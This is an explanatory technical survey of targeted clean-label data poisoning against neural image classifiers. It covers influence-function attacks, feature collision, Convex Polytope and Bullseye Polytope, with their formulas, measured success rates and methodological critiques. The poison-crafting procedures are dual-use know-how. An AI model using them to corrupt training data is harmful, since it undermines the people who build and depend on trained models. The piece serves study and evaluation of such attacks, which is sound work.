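# Targeted data poisoning of neural networks: attacks, measured success rates and the distance from theory

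## What targeted poisoning is and how success is measured

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds a small number of training examples so that the trained machine-learning system errs on one chosen input or subject and otherwise behaves normally. The earliest known poisoning attack of any kind, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates from 2006 and was against a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Research on targeted poisoning has mostly dealt with neural networks that classify images, partly because pixel values vary smoothly, which suits methods that make many small adjustments.

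*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to reject a competitor's email. She cannot alter the competitor's message, but she can email people inside the organisation that runs the filter, expecting some of her emails to end up in the training data for the filter's next version. If she writes them well, the new filter sends the competitor's message to spam and treats other mail as before. She wants the filter to keep working because a useless one would alert its owner.

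The competitor's message is the *target*, x_t, an input that the attacker wants the trained network to misclassify. The target is not in the training set, and the attacker does not alter it. "Spam" is the *adversarial label*, y_adv, the wrong class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target. The retailer's emails are the *poisons*, and the *victim* is whoever trains on them, or the resulting network. With images, an attacker usually makes each poison from an ordinary picture, called its *base image*.

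### Three attacks that resemble it

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a network already in use, rather than its training data. For example, a person might wear patterned glasses to confuse a face recogniser. Evasion isn't possible when the attacker can't control the input, as with the competitor's email, or at a staffed security desk, where a guard can have the glasses removed. Poisoning is still possible in both cases.

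An availability, or indiscriminate, attack tries to make the system bad at everything. In an early example from 2008 that NIST describes, Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject good messages. The filter's owner can see this damage in its ordinary accuracy figures, which targeted poisoning barely changes.

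Backdoor attacks are the most similar to targeted poisoning. The attacker also poisons the training data, but ties the error to a *trigger*, such as a small patch of pixels, and the network then misclassifies any input that contains it. The attacker therefore needs access both before training and at test time. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes this as a trade-off, because the extra access lets the attacker avoid choosing in advance which images the network will get wrong. A targeted attacker must choose the target in advance but doesn't need to alter it. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks on an unaltered target *triggerless*. The term is useful because "targeted" alone is ambiguous, and the paper itself applies "targeted misclassification" to both kinds of attack. It also points out that a triggerless attack need not be limited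 to a single image, and there are attacks on whole subgroups of the data.

### Weights, loss and features

A neural network is a long formula whose adjustable constants, the weights θ, usually start out random. It takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a probability for each class. The *loss* measures how badly that output fits the image's label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

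Training lowers the average loss over the training set. For each small batch of images, the computer calculates the *gradient*, a list of slopes showing how the loss would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole set is an epoch. In *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), the victim networks trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 125, which comes to 80,000 steps. An attacker can also hold the weights fixed and calculate how the loss would change with each pixel of an image. Most of the attacks on images rely on gradients of this sort.

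To understand poisoning, it helps to think of the network as two parts. All the layers before the last make up the *feature extractor*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. InceptionV3, which Shafahi and colleagues used in one of their experiments, produces 2,048 features per image. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in feature space. Two images with nearly identical features will almost always get the same label, however different they look to a person.

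### Two optimisations, one inside the other

Let X_c be the clean training images, X_p the poisons, and θ(X_p) the weights with which the victim ends up after training on both. Huang and colleagues write the attacker's task as a nested pair of problems:

In the outer problem, the attacker chooses X_p to minimise L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ(X_p)). In the inner problem, the victim trains the model to find θ(X_p), the θ that minimises L_train(X_c ∪ X_p; θ).

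L_adv is a loss that falls as the network comes to favour y_adv for the target, and L_train is the ordinary training loss. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from essentially the same pair.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) separates targeted from indiscriminate poisoning by the attacker's objective. In targeted poisoning, the attacker and the victim each solve a minimisation problem, whereas an indiscriminate attacker maximises a loss on ordinary data that the victim is trying to minimise. A targeted attacker's goal conflicts less with the victim's, because a network can fit its training set very well and still classify one particular parrot image as a dog.

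The outer problem has no term that preserves the network's accuracy on other inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives a version with a second term, the loss on a set of clean images, which penalizes poisons that reduce that accuracy. *MetaPoison* omits this term, and Huang and colleagues instead check the accuracy after training.

### The mislabelled copy

An attacker who controls labels as well as images needs none of this. She can add the target x_t itself to the training set with the label y_adv. The loss on (x_t, y_adv), which she wants to be small, is then part of the total loss that the victim's training minimizes, and a network with enough capacity to fit every training example will fit this one too.

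Shafahi and colleagues mention this as a straightforward attack that needs a single poison. NIST describes an attacker who inserts several mislabelled examples, and says researchers mostly study attackers without control of labels because this method is easy. Neither source measures how well the attack works. It depends on the network memorising an odd example. Stopping training early or penalising large weights might prevent the network from memorising a single copy, though more copies would presumably help the attacker. The attack is still a hard baseline to beat, and a more elaborate attack that also needs control of the labels should offer some advantage over it.

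Adding a mislabelled copy of the target doesn't work when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. A reviewer who finds a parrot marked "dog" will correct the label, and the network will then learn the right answer from the corrected example. Similarly, in malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or another outside process labels it. In a *clean-label attack*, every poison carries the label a human would give it. For the parrot, the poisons would typically be pictures of dogs, labelled "dog", with changes to the pixels too slight to notice. The parrot itself never appears in the training set. Most of the research since 2018 has tried to find out when correctly labelled pictures like these can make a network misclassify a single target.

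### Why nobody solves the problem exactly

Without the shortcut, the attacker faces the nested problem again. The poisons affect the outer loss only through the trained parameters θ(X_p), so to decide whether to brighten one pixel of one poison, she would have to know how that change would affect the outcome of the victim's entire training run.

For simple classifiers there is a way round. *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes as a common trick the replacement of the inner problem by the condition that holds at its solution. For a smooth loss, that condition is a training gradient of zero. Differentiating it gives the response of the final weights to the poisons:

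> dθ/dX_p = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇L_train)/∂X_p

Here ∇L_train is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, with one row and one column for every weight. The formula is usable for a linear model, which has few weights and typically a single minimum. A deep network may have millions of weights, which makes H enormous, and its training loss has many minima. Where training ends depends on the random starting weights and batch order, and the attacker normally knows neither.

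The other exact method is to trace the derivative back through every step of training. Huang and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 100,000 steps in their setting and add that numerical error builds up along the way. Muñoz-González and colleagues, who adapted this kind of method to poisoning in 2017, concluded from their results that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms do. Later work contradicted this conclusion. Shafahi and colleagues avoided the nested problem in 2018 by working on the features, and *MetaPoison* approximated it in 2020.

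The attacker usually computes poisons on a *surrogate*, a network she trains to stand in for the victim's. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on a single surrogate overfitted to that network's weights and did not work on a freshly initialised one. Instead of an exact solution for one network, the attacker therefore needs poisons that work well on average over the training runs the victim might carry out.

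### What an experiment has to fix

The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, dog and airplane. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. It is drawn from ImageNet, a far larger collection of ordinary photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet are often used as ready-made feature extractors.

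A *white-box* attacker knows the victim's network and a *black-box* attacker does not, but the terms are used loosely. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data, and uses an intermediate class, "gray-box", for those who know the network and its weights but not the data. Shafahi and colleagues assumed an attacker of this intermediate kind, and Huang and colleagues call the same setting white-box. If the victim starts from random weights, even a white-box attacker cannot know the final weights. Xu and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) instead sorts attackers by whether they have the test data, the training procedure, or just the training data. A targeted attacker always has one piece of the test data, x_t, and Cinà and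 colleagues remark that earlier work did not spell out how much some attacks depend on this.

**The size of the change.** The *poison fraction*, ρ, is the share of the training set that consists of poisons, so 500 poisons in CIFAR-10's 50,000 images make ρ = 1%. The share alone does not settle how strong an attacker is. Schwarzschild and colleagues held ρ at 1% while they varied the size of the training set, and success rates moved with no consistent trend, so an experiment should state the number of poisons as well. The *pixel bound*, ε, is the most by which any pixel of a poison may differ from its base image, on a scale of 0 to 255. At ε = 8, now a common choice, a pixel of value 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some earlier experiments allowed 25.5, or merely penalised large changes without a cap, and at that size the claim that the poisons look natural becomes doubtful. (Notation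 varies between papers: Xu and colleagues write ε for the poison fraction.)

**How the victim trains.** In *transfer learning*, the victim reuses a pretrained feature extractor for a new task. If the victim freezes the extractor, only the last layer learns, so an attacker who has the same extractor can compute in advance where the target and every poison will lie in feature space. Training then moves only the decision boundary. If the victim keeps training the extractor, the features change too, and a poison that lay near the target may move away from it. In *training from scratch*, all layers start from random weights and learn from the poisoned data. Papers use "fine-tuning" inconsistently. Cinà and colleagues use it for the frozen case, while other papers use it to mean that every layer changes.

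**What counts as success.** Usually, an attack succeeds only if the network gives x_t the label y_adv. If the network labels the parrot a cat instead, it is wrong, but the attack has still failed. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials that succeed, but papers define a trial differently. Schwarzschild and colleagues draw a new target and new base images at random for each trial. Xu and colleagues, when they train from scratch, retrain eight times for the same target and the same y_adv, so each pair has its own success rate, measured in steps of 12.5 percentage points. A 50% rate in the first design can mean that the attack always succeeds on half of the targets and never on the others, while a 50% rate for a single pair in the second means that the outcome depends on randomness in training. Every trial requires retraining the network, so the number of trials is often small and the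 margin of error wide. Papers should also report the network's accuracy on all other test inputs, because an attack that severely reduces it is no longer targeted.

These rates cover only attacks that people have tried. A low rate does not show that a victim is safe, because a better attack may exist. Showing safety requires a *certificate*, a proof that a given prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned.

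## One poisoned image against a frozen feature extractor

The first hidden clean-label attacks on accurate neural networks were against victims who froze a pretrained feature extractor and trained only the last layer. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) made a network misclassify a chosen image by changing a different training image too slightly for anyone to see, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. A year later, Shafahi and colleagues published a simpler method that worked on every target they tried with a frozen feature extractor, but a single poison failed when all the layers kept training.

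### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or looked slightly different, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. Koh and Liang mainly wanted to explain predictions by finding the training examples responsible for them. An attacker can use the same calculation to find the change to a training image that would most damage the prediction for the target.

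Suppose the attacker changes the pixels of one training image, x_i, by a small amount δ, and the training set has n images. The loss on the target, measured with its correct label, then changes by about

> ΔL(x_t) ≈ −(1/n) · ∇L(x_t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · M · δ

Here M is the matrix describing how each pixel of x_i affects the gradient that x_i contributes to training. As in the earlier formula for simple classifiers, H⁻¹ converts the change in that gradient into a shift of the final weights. The target's gradient then converts that shift into a change in the target's loss, and the attacker picks δ to make this loss rise. To avoid computing H⁻¹, Koh and Liang approximate its product with the target's gradient once for each target, then reuse the result for every training image.

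Koh and Liang tested the attack on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, using InceptionV3 as a frozen feature extractor and 900 training images of each animal. The formula should be accurate here because they trained only the last layer, which is linear and takes InceptionV3's 2,048 features as input. They shifted the pixels of a training image slightly in the direction the formula gave, retrained the last layer, recalculated the direction, and repeated this 100 times.

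The clean network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang targeted each of the 591 in turn, and by altering one training image they flipped the prediction for 335 of them, or 57%. Altering two images raised the rate to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. One image is about 0.06% of the 1,800 in the training set. However, the attacker must know the whole training set, because H depends on all of it and the attack repeatedly retrains the last layer.

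It is less clear how she would deliver the poison. Koh and Liang required it to have the same 8-bit representation as its base image, which means that both round to the same whole-number pixel values. Taken literally, the two would be identical once someone saved them as ordinary image files, and the attacker would have to hand over unrounded numbers. (Shafahi and colleagues describe the limit in this experiment as ε = 2, which would leave room for changes that survive saving.)

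The poison moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class in pixel space, but by roughly the whole of that distance in feature space. A defender might therefore detect the poison by examining the features, even though the change to the image is invisible.

Koh and Liang also found that ambiguous images make good poisons, because an example with a high loss has more influence on the weights. In a separate test, they targeted 30 photographs of the first author's dog at once. Altering a single training picture that showed both a dog and a fish flipped the predictions for 16 of the 30. They expected the attack to get harder with more training data, since it works by making the last layer overfit in a direction where the features vary little.

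Influence functions were less reliable for networks in which every layer trains. Koh and Liang had checked their estimates on one such network, with about 2,600 weights, and found a correlation of 0.86 with the results of actual retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested more and larger networks and found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. On a small dataset of flower measurements, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the rank correlation with actual retraining from 0.82 to 0.56.

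*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also used influence functions, editing 100 images, or 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training data, and found that this could compete with inserting explicit poison samples. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in vision models, and that its effects shrink further when transformers (the design behind most language models) train for longer.

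### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues didn't try to calculate how training would respond to a poison. Instead they altered a picture of, say, a dog until its features nearly matched those of a particular fish, and called this a feature collision. The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

> ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f is the feature extractor and b is the base image, taken from the class y_adv. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the poison and those of the target. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of the poison and those of the base image, and a larger β keeps the poison looking more like its base. Nothing in the formula depends on the victim's training data, so the attacker needs only the extractor with its exact weights.

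The search starts at the base image and alternates between two steps. One is an ordinary gradient step of size λ, which changes the pixels so as to bring the features closer to the target's:

> x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖²

The other pulls the result back towards the base image:

> x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

This is a weighted average. With λβ = 0.25, the new image is four fifths x̂ and one fifth b. The search can succeed because many tiny pixel changes, chosen together, can move an image a long way in feature space. Evasion attacks exploit the same weakness.

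A clean network would call the finished poison a fish, since its features lie among those of the fish. Its label is "dog", so training adjusts the last layer until the poison falls on the dog side of the boundary. The target is close by and usually ends up there too. To see how close it has to be, write the last layer's score as s(x) = w·f(x) + c, with a positive score meaning "dog". For any two images, the difference in score is at most the length of w times the distance between their features:

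> |s(x_t) − s(p)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖f(x_t) − f(p)‖

If training gives the poison p a score above the right-hand side, the classifier must label the target a dog. Shafahi and colleagues stopped each search when the feature distance fell below 3, or after a fixed number of rounds. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, pointed out that Suciu and colleagues had already made poisons that resembled a target in feature space and a harmless image in pixel space. In their evaluation, however, poisons made up at least 12.5% of every training batch, which an attacker could rarely arrange.

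### The test on 1,099 targets

Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and task as Koh and Liang, with the same 900 training images per class. They targeted each of their 1,099 test images in turn. For each target, they made a single poison, added it to the training set and trained the last layer from random weights. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on the test images fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%, and by 0.4% in the worst case.

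Shafahi and colleagues also measured how far the boundary turned by comparing the last layer's weights after training with and without the poison. The average angle was 23 degrees, and most of the turn happened in the first epoch. They took this as confirmation that the target changes class because the boundary moves, but with a frozen extractor the target's class can't change any other way. The size of the angle is harder to interpret, because the last layer started from random weights and many boundaries fit the training set perfectly. Two networks trained without the poison might also differ by several degrees, and they don't report that comparison.

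The boundary can turn 23 degrees with almost no loss of accuracy because 1,801 images can't fill a space of 2,048 dimensions, which leaves room for it to turn in directions in which the ordinary images hardly vary. Koh and Liang had noticed that their poisons exploited directions like these.

The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training examples, including the poison. Requiring a particular score on every example gives 1,801 equations in 2,048 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions as long as the equations are independent. The last layer can therefore fit every example, however unusual, and in the experiments it classified all the training images correctly every time. A victim with far more examples than weights might leave a lone poison on the wrong side of the boundary, and the target's classification would then not change. Shafahi and colleagues gave essentially this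 reason for not expecting 100% success in general.

Two variations also had a 100% success rate. In one, Shafahi and colleagues replaced the penalty on pixel changes with a strict bound of ε = 2. In the other, they added cats as a third class and attacked 100 targets. The three-class result may still reflect overfitting, because the new class added 900 examples but 2,048 weights, making it even easier to fit every example.

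Feature collision's 100% success rate, against 57% for Koh and Liang's attack, does not show that it is a much better method. One of the NIPS reviewers objected that pixel changes had been measured differently for the two attacks. If Koh and Liang's poisons did round to their base images, the test at ε = 2 only partly answers this objection. Koh and Liang also altered an image already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new one.

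More recent work suggests that linear classifiers are fragile in any case. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) covers attackers who change labels rather than pixels. In one example, relabelling two training images of a handwritten 0 as 4 makes a linear classifier misclassify another 0 as a 4. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned training example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear classifier, even if the attacker knows only general properties of the data. The proof applies to inputs with a trigger, so it doesn't explain the result with unaltered fish images.

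Feature collision succeeded much less often in later tests on frozen extractors. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a 22% success rate on CIFAR-10 in 2021. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured between 15% and 35% in sets of 20 trials, even with 500 poisons.

### When all the layers train

In their other main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues let every layer change. They used CIFAR-10 and a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. It classified only 74.5% of clean test images correctly, but it was quick to train, which mattered because the experiment required hundreds of training runs.

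The network began with weights already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, then trained for ten more epochs, in very small steps, with the poisons included. Schwarzschild and colleagues later pointed out that both stages used the same clean images. In effect, the attacker could tamper with the training set only for the last ten epochs.

Shafahi and colleagues first tried one poison, an image of a frog altered so that the clean network gave it almost the same features as a particular airplane image. After training, the poison was back among the frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary had not moved. They attribute this to the poison's dependence on flaws in the early layers, where small pixel changes have too much effect. Training on the poison with the label "frog" pushes the network to correct those flaws. The poison then has the features of a frog again, and the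 last layer does not need to adjust. Defenders use the same process in *adversarial training*, where they train a network on slightly altered images with correct labels so that it resists evasion.

The attacker therefore needs a resemblance that the early layers can't easily remove. Shafahi and colleagues got one by blending a faint copy of the target into each base image before making the poison:

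> b ← γ·x_t + (1 − γ)·b

Shafahi and colleagues called this watermarking, and γ is the opacity of the overlay. At γ = 0.3, a pixel of 100 in the base image and 200 in the target becomes 130. An overlay of this strength can change a pixel by as much as 76 out of 255, more than nine times the now common bound of 8. They believed that an unsuspecting person would almost certainly still label such a picture correctly, although they found the overlay noticeable at 50% opacity. They also admitted that the frog images blended with airplanes don't always look clean. A clean-label attack is much less dangerous if a reviewer can see the airplane in the frog image.

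The overlay worked in combination with many poisons, each made from a different base image. The network can defeat a single poison by separating that one image from the target, but with 50 it has to find features that separate the target from all of them while keeping the target with its own class. The small AlexNet often failed to do so. With 50 poisons (ρ of about 0.1%) and a 30% overlay, about 60% of the attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. The success rate rose steadily as Shafahi and colleagues went from one poison to 70, and it fell when they used a fainter overlay.

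They also removed one ingredient at a time in attacks on a single airplane. The attack failed without the overlay, without the search for a collision, and when all 50 poisons came from the same base image. The last failure fits the comparison with adversarial training, in which a network learns to ignore alterations by repeatedly seeing altered versions of a picture. A test on one airplane is weak evidence that every target requires all three ingredients.

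In the successful attacks, the boundary turned by only fractions of a degree. As training pulled the poisons back towards the dogs, the target bird moved with them because they shared features, and it crossed the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that poisoning turns the boundary to take in the target when the extractor is frozen, but draws the target across the boundary when the extractor keeps training.

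One reviewer found this contrast "too speculative" because the experiments used different networks and different data, and asked for both kinds of training to be tested on CIFAR-10. A difference between the networks' last layers could also exaggerate the contrast. The dog-or-fish network's last layer started from random weights, while AlexNet's was already trained and was updated in tiny steps, so AlexNet's boundary would probably have barely moved whatever the poisons did. The plots of the features show the target moving, which is better evidence for the second mechanism than the small angle is.

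Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence, using 50 poisoned frogs for each. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes. They reasoned that such outliers have few training images of their own class nearby, so the network can change its classification there without misclassifying many other images.

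Each setting in the main series had only 30 trials, so a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the 53% also comes from 30 trials, the 17-point gap between outlying and random airplanes is only about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that all the trials used the same pretrained network, so the results don't show how much the success rate would vary between networks.

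In both experiments the attacker also had the exact network the victim started from. A reviewer asked for tests without that knowledge, but the published paper has none. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the victim's network. Different extractors compute different features for the same image, so a poison whose features match the target's in one network may have features far from the target's in another.

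## Poisons that surround the target, for networks the attacker cannot see

A feature collision relies on a pattern of tiny pixel changes that one network's weights amplify toward the target's features. Another network's weights may amplify the same pattern in a different direction, or hardly at all, so a poison made on one network can miss the target in another.

One remedy is to make poisons that collide with the target in many surrogates at once, in the hope that they also collide in the victim's network. Tramèr and colleagues gave some reason for this hope in 2017, when they found that models trained on the same data tend to share directions in which small changes cause errors. Zhu, Huang and colleagues tried the remedy in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), and it often failed on networks outside the set of surrogates. It also made the poisons easier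 to notice, because each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of features for every poison to match, and the search tended to match them by adding visible traces of the target to the picture. When they altered photographs of hooks to collide with a fish, one poison acquired a visible fish tail and another almost a whole fish. They therefore looked for a weaker condition than collision that would still change the target's label, and called the resulting attack Convex Polytope.

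### Why enclosing the target is enough

Suppose a network has only two features, so that each image is a point in a plane and the last layer divides the plane with a straight line. The target, a frog, is at (3, 3). A poisoned ship at (3.5, 3) is very close, but the vertical line x = 3.25 still separates the two, and training may well produce such a line if there are real frogs on the target's side.

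Now place three poisoned ships at (1, 3), (5, 1) and (3, 5). None of them is closer than 2 units to the frog, yet no straight line can have all three ships on one side and the frog on the other. To see why, take the last layer's score again, s(x) = w·f(x) + c, with a positive score now meaning "ship". The frog's features are the average of the three poisons' features, so its score is the average of their scores:

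> s(x_t) = (s(p₁) + s(p₂) + s(p₃)) / 3

If the classifier labels all three poisons "ship", all three scores are positive, and so is their average. Any other point inside the triangle is also an average of the corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so its score is positive too. With more features and more poisons, the triangle becomes a convex polytope, the solid shape that has the poisons as its corners. With ten classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the ship score and each of the other nine scores.

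Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier labels every poison a ship and the target something else. Its boundary crosses the shortest line from the target to the polytope at a right angle.

The guarantee requires the victim to label every poison y_adv, and it requires the target to lie inside the polytope in the victim's own feature space, which the attacker can't check. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while a feature extractor may produce hundreds or thousands of features. In a network that the attacker has never seen, the target will therefore almost never lie exactly inside. If r is the gap between the target's features and some weighted average of the poisons' features, the score becomes

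> s(x_t) = c₁s(p₁) + … + c_k s(p_k) + w·r

where k is the number of poisons and c₁ to c_k are the weights. The attack still succeeds if the last term is too small to cancel the others. Enclosure helps here because the target only has to be near some point of the polytope, whereas a collision requires it to be near one of the corners.

### How Convex Polytope makes its poisons

With f_i as the feature extractor of surrogate i, the attacker looks for the poisons p_j and weights c_ij that minimise

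> Σ_i ‖f_i(x_t) − Σ_j c_ij f_i(p_j)‖² / ‖f_i(x_t)‖²

Each poison must also stay within ε of its base image. The division stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. The weights can differ between surrogates, so the target may lie in a different part of the polytope for each one.

The search alternates between finding the best weights for the current poisons and taking one gradient step on the poisons' pixels. After each gradient step, it cuts back any change larger than ε. It also uses *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network, so every step uses slightly different versions of the surrogates. This gives some of the benefit of a larger collection of surrogates without the memory needed to store one.

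If the victim keeps training the extractor, Zhu and colleagues try to surround the target with poisons in the feature space of several layers in each surrogate. They reasoned that earlier layers separate the classes less well, so the target is more likely to move away from its own class there, and that the extra layers act as additional, more varied surrogates.

### The tests on unseen networks

Zhu and colleagues trained all their networks on 48,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. From the remaining 2,000 they took 50 images per class as the victim's data for transfer learning, and used five of the ships to make poisons against a single frog. They repeated this for 50 frogs. The five poisons are about a tenth of the ships and 1% of the 500 images. This 1% is ten times the poison fraction in Shafahi and colleagues' attack with 50 poisons, because the victim's dataset is much smaller.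 They also set ε at 25.5 and chose training settings that made the victim overfit the 500 images.

The attacker had 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures. Six of the eight victims had the same architectures as the surrogates but different random weights. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had architectures the attacker did not use.

With a frozen extractor, colliding with the target in all the surrogates succeeded at most 50% of the time against each victim. Convex Polytope's success rate was above or close to 50% against most victims. The paper's summary gives a rate of "over 50%" with 1% of the training set poisoned, but this describes the attack's results against some victims, not its average. With 50 targets per victim, a 50% success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

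When the victim trained all its layers, enclosing the target only in the last layer's features almost never worked. It failed on every target against ResNet50, even though ResNet50 was among the surrogates. Applying the attack to several layers raised the success rate above 60% against all four surrogate architectures in this test, but it still rarely worked against GoogLeNet, which was not a surrogate and has a rather different design. Until Zhu and colleagues fixed a bug in January 2020, the published code did not pass the setting for training all layers to the part that makes the poisons. Anyone who tried to reproduce these results with the earlier code may have got much lower rates.

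### Moving the target to the centre

Convex Polytope's objective is zero whenever the target is in the polytope, even on its surface. In the example with two features, a target at (2, 4) lies halfway along the side between the poisons at (1, 3) and (3, 5). Weights of ½, ½ and 0 reproduce its features exactly, so continuing the search cannot lower the objective. But if the target's features are even slightly further out in another network, a line can separate the target from the triangle. A target at (3, 3), by contrast, could shift by almost 0.9 units in any direction and remain inside.

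Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, identified this weakness and proposed fixing all the weights at 1/k, so that the attacker minimises

> Σ_i ‖f_i(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j f_i(p_j)‖² / ‖f_i(x_t)‖²

The objective now keeps falling until the target is at the centre of the poisons. The equation for the target's score suggests another advantage of equal weights, because the score then depends on the average of all the poisons. With uneven weights it depends mainly on a few, and the attack may fail if the victim gives one of those the wrong label.

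Collision requires each poison to match the target separately. Zhu and colleagues had described it as the special case of their objective in which all the weights are equal, but Aghakhani and colleagues point out that equal weights require only the poisons' average to match the target, so the poisons themselves can be far apart.

Convex Polytope's search starts from equal weights, but they become uneven almost immediately because the search gives more weight to the poisons already closest to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues measured this unevenness by the entropy of the weights, which for five poisons is highest, at 2.32 bits, when the weights are equal. Convex Polytope's weights settled at an average of about 1.70 bits, roughly the entropy of three equally weighted poisons.

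To check whether the improvement came from centring the target or just from fixing the weights, they tried nine other sets of fixed weights, which placed the target off centre by varying amounts. Success rates were generally higher the more even the weights were, especially against the two held-out architectures. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement comes from centring the target.

### Gains in success and speed

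Aghakhani and colleagues repeated Zhu and colleagues' experiment with the same frogs, ships and victims. The best-known version of their attack averages each poison's features over three random draws of dropout at every step, since fixed weights make the search more sensitive to that randomness. With a frozen extractor, its success rate was 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, averaged over the victims and the whole search. This average is also higher for an attack that reaches the same final rate sooner.

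Bullseye Polytope's gain over Convex Polytope was 26.75 points when all the layers were trained, or 18.25 without the repeated draws. Neither attack transferred to GoogLeNet. Both searches stopped after 1,500 steps here, though Zhu and colleagues had allowed up to 4,000, so Convex Polytope might have done better with more steps. But it already took 1,180 minutes per target, compared with 98 for Bullseye Polytope with three draws.

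Bullseye Polytope saves time mainly by skipping Convex Polytope's search for weights. With a frozen extractor, Convex Polytope took about 17 hours to make a set of five poisons, including 15 hours on the weights, while the basic version of Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes. Speed matters to researchers as well as attackers, because each trial needs a new set of poisons and slow attacks lead to small experiments.

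Aghakhani and colleagues could therefore test a wider range of conditions, stopping each search after 800 steps. Against frozen extractors, the average success rate was 28% with three poisons, 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. With five poisons, lowering ε from 25.5 to about 8 reduced the success rate only to 33%, and raising ε to about 76 hardly improved it. The smaller bound is more relevant because they acknowledge that their poisons usually contain noticeable noise, with far less at ε = 8.

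They traced most failures to real frog images in the victim's data that lay very close to the target. These images kept the target classified as a frog and often caused some of the poisons to be classified as frogs too. With five poisons, the victim networks classified only 84% of the poisons as ships, so the condition for the convexity guarantee often failed. Adding poisons did not generally bring the target closer to their centre, but it made them more likely to outnumber the nearby frogs.

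Across all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets for each, about 41% of attacks succeeded, so frogs and ships were not an especially easy pair. Success varied widely between pairs. Attacks that tried to get a dog classified as a cat succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, but those that tried to get a dog classified as a deer succeeded in only 7.

In most of these tests, the attacker had the same images on which the victim had pretrained its extractor. Zhu and colleagues also tried surrogates trained on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, and concluded that Convex Polytope could remain powerful without the victim's training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues ran a similar test, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and centring the target gave almost no advantage. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' later tests on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time against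 a known extractor but only 8.5% against unknown ones. Surrounding the target was supposed to make knowledge of the victim's extractor unnecessary, but when Han and colleagues used Bullseye Polytope to test a defence in 2026, they still gave the attacker the victim's pretrained extractor.

### Several photographs of one object

An attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a particular car can't know which photograph the camera will take. Aghakhani and colleagues extended their attack to this case by averaging the features of several photographs of the same object and centring the poisons on that average. A good extractor should give similar features to all pictures of one car, so the features of pictures the attacker has never seen may also fall near the average.

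They tested this on photographs of cars taken every 3 to 4 degrees through a full turn. The networks, trained on CIFAR-10, tended to mistake cars for ships, so the tests used "frog" as y_adv and included only the 14 cars that the networks classified correctly more than 90% of the time. The attacker had between one and ten evenly spaced views of each car, but always made five poisons. The success rate here is the share of the remaining views that the victim labels "frog".

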